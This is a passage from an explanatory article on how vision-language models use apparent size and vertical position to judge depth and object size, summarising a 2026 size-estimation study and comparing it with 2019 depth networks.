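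The effect was much weaker on real photographs, where accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.9% under size conflict and from 75.0% to 80.6% under vertical conflict. Gemma-4-12B's accuracy fell on both, even though a probe could recover the depth order from its features too. The probe had an advantage because, unlike the model, it learned from labelled examples of the same kind of scene. For instance, the probe could have learned to use the haze in those scenes.

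### Judging an object's size in centimetres

The third study, *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), tested estimates of objects' size instead of their distance. Meivar, Perek and colleagues photographed 70 everyday scenes and measured the objects with a tape, which gave them 331 questions such as how tall a microwave is. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true size.

The best of the 12 VLMs tested got 30.8% of the questions right. ChatGPT 5.5, given only the text of the questions, got 36.9% right, and one person who looked at the photos got 39.3%. Much of this task therefore depends on knowing how large such objects usually are.

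To find out what the VLMs used from the image, Meivar and colleagues covered or altered parts of it and repeated the question:

| Change to the image | Result |
|---|---|
| Show a different object in place of the one in the question | Accuracy fell reliably in 8 of 12 models, by up to 20.3 percentage points |
| Show only the object, compared with a random patch of equal area | The object helped reliably in 6 of 12 models |
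| Add a thin ring of surroundings to the object | Accuracy rose reliably in 5 of 12 models |
| Enlarge the object by 1.4 or shrink it to 0.6 of its size | No model's answers changed in proportion |
| Bend the whole image as a curved lens would | Accuracy fell reliably under both kinds of distortion in 1 of 12 models |

The models' answers depended most on the object's identity, and apparent size had little consistent effect. If a model estimated size from the object's apparent size alone, its answer for the enlarged object would be 1.4 / 0.6, or 2.33, times its answer for the shrunken one. Enlarging the object typically left the answer unchanged in all 12 models. Shrinking it lowered the accuracy of several models, but only two of them tended to give smaller answers.

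This result is compatible with the other two studies, in which apparent size swayed the models, because an object that looks larger may simply be nearer. The experimenters had removed everything around the object, so apparent size was the only evidence of a change in distance. It was therefore sensible to give the same size in centimetres, and a model that used apparent size to judge distance could have done so.

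Meivar and colleagues conclude from the lens distortion test that most models hardly use the geometry of the scene. That conclusion is less certain because modest distortion may leave enough perspective to judge size roughly. The test also covers only size in centimetres, and a model that doesn't use perspective to estimate size could still use it to compare two distances.

### Why size sways these models but not the 2019 networks

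Apparent size affected VLMs' answers in two kinds of rendered scene and, for most models, in real photographs, but shrinking a pasted car did not change the 2019 networks' estimates. Part of the difference comes from the other cues in the images. The pasted car's ground contact point still indicated a clear distance, while the two objects in the VLM tests of size conflict were at about the same height in the image, so the models could not use vertical position to answer.

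A choice between two objects can also reveal a very small influence. Suppose object A is 4 metres away and object B is 5, but their vertical position suggests 4.5 metres for both. A looks small, so its size suggests 6 metres, and B looks large, so its size suggests 3. A model that gives position a weight of 90% and size a weight of 10% estimates

**A: 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.65 metres**

**B: 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.35 metres**

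It chooses B, the wrong object, and would do so in every scene like this one. In the earlier example of a car pasted in at half its size, the same weights raised the estimate only from 15 to 16.5 metres. A model that relies only slightly on size could therefore fail one test completely and change its estimate only a little in the other.

VLMs are also trained differently, on text and on far more varied images than KITTI's street scenes, and may have picked up a general association between "larger" and "closer". A depth network outputs its depth estimate directly, but a VLM has to answer in words. Qwen3-VL-8B often named the wrong object even when a probe could recover the right order from its features, so a VLM's wrong answer may come from how it turns its features into words.
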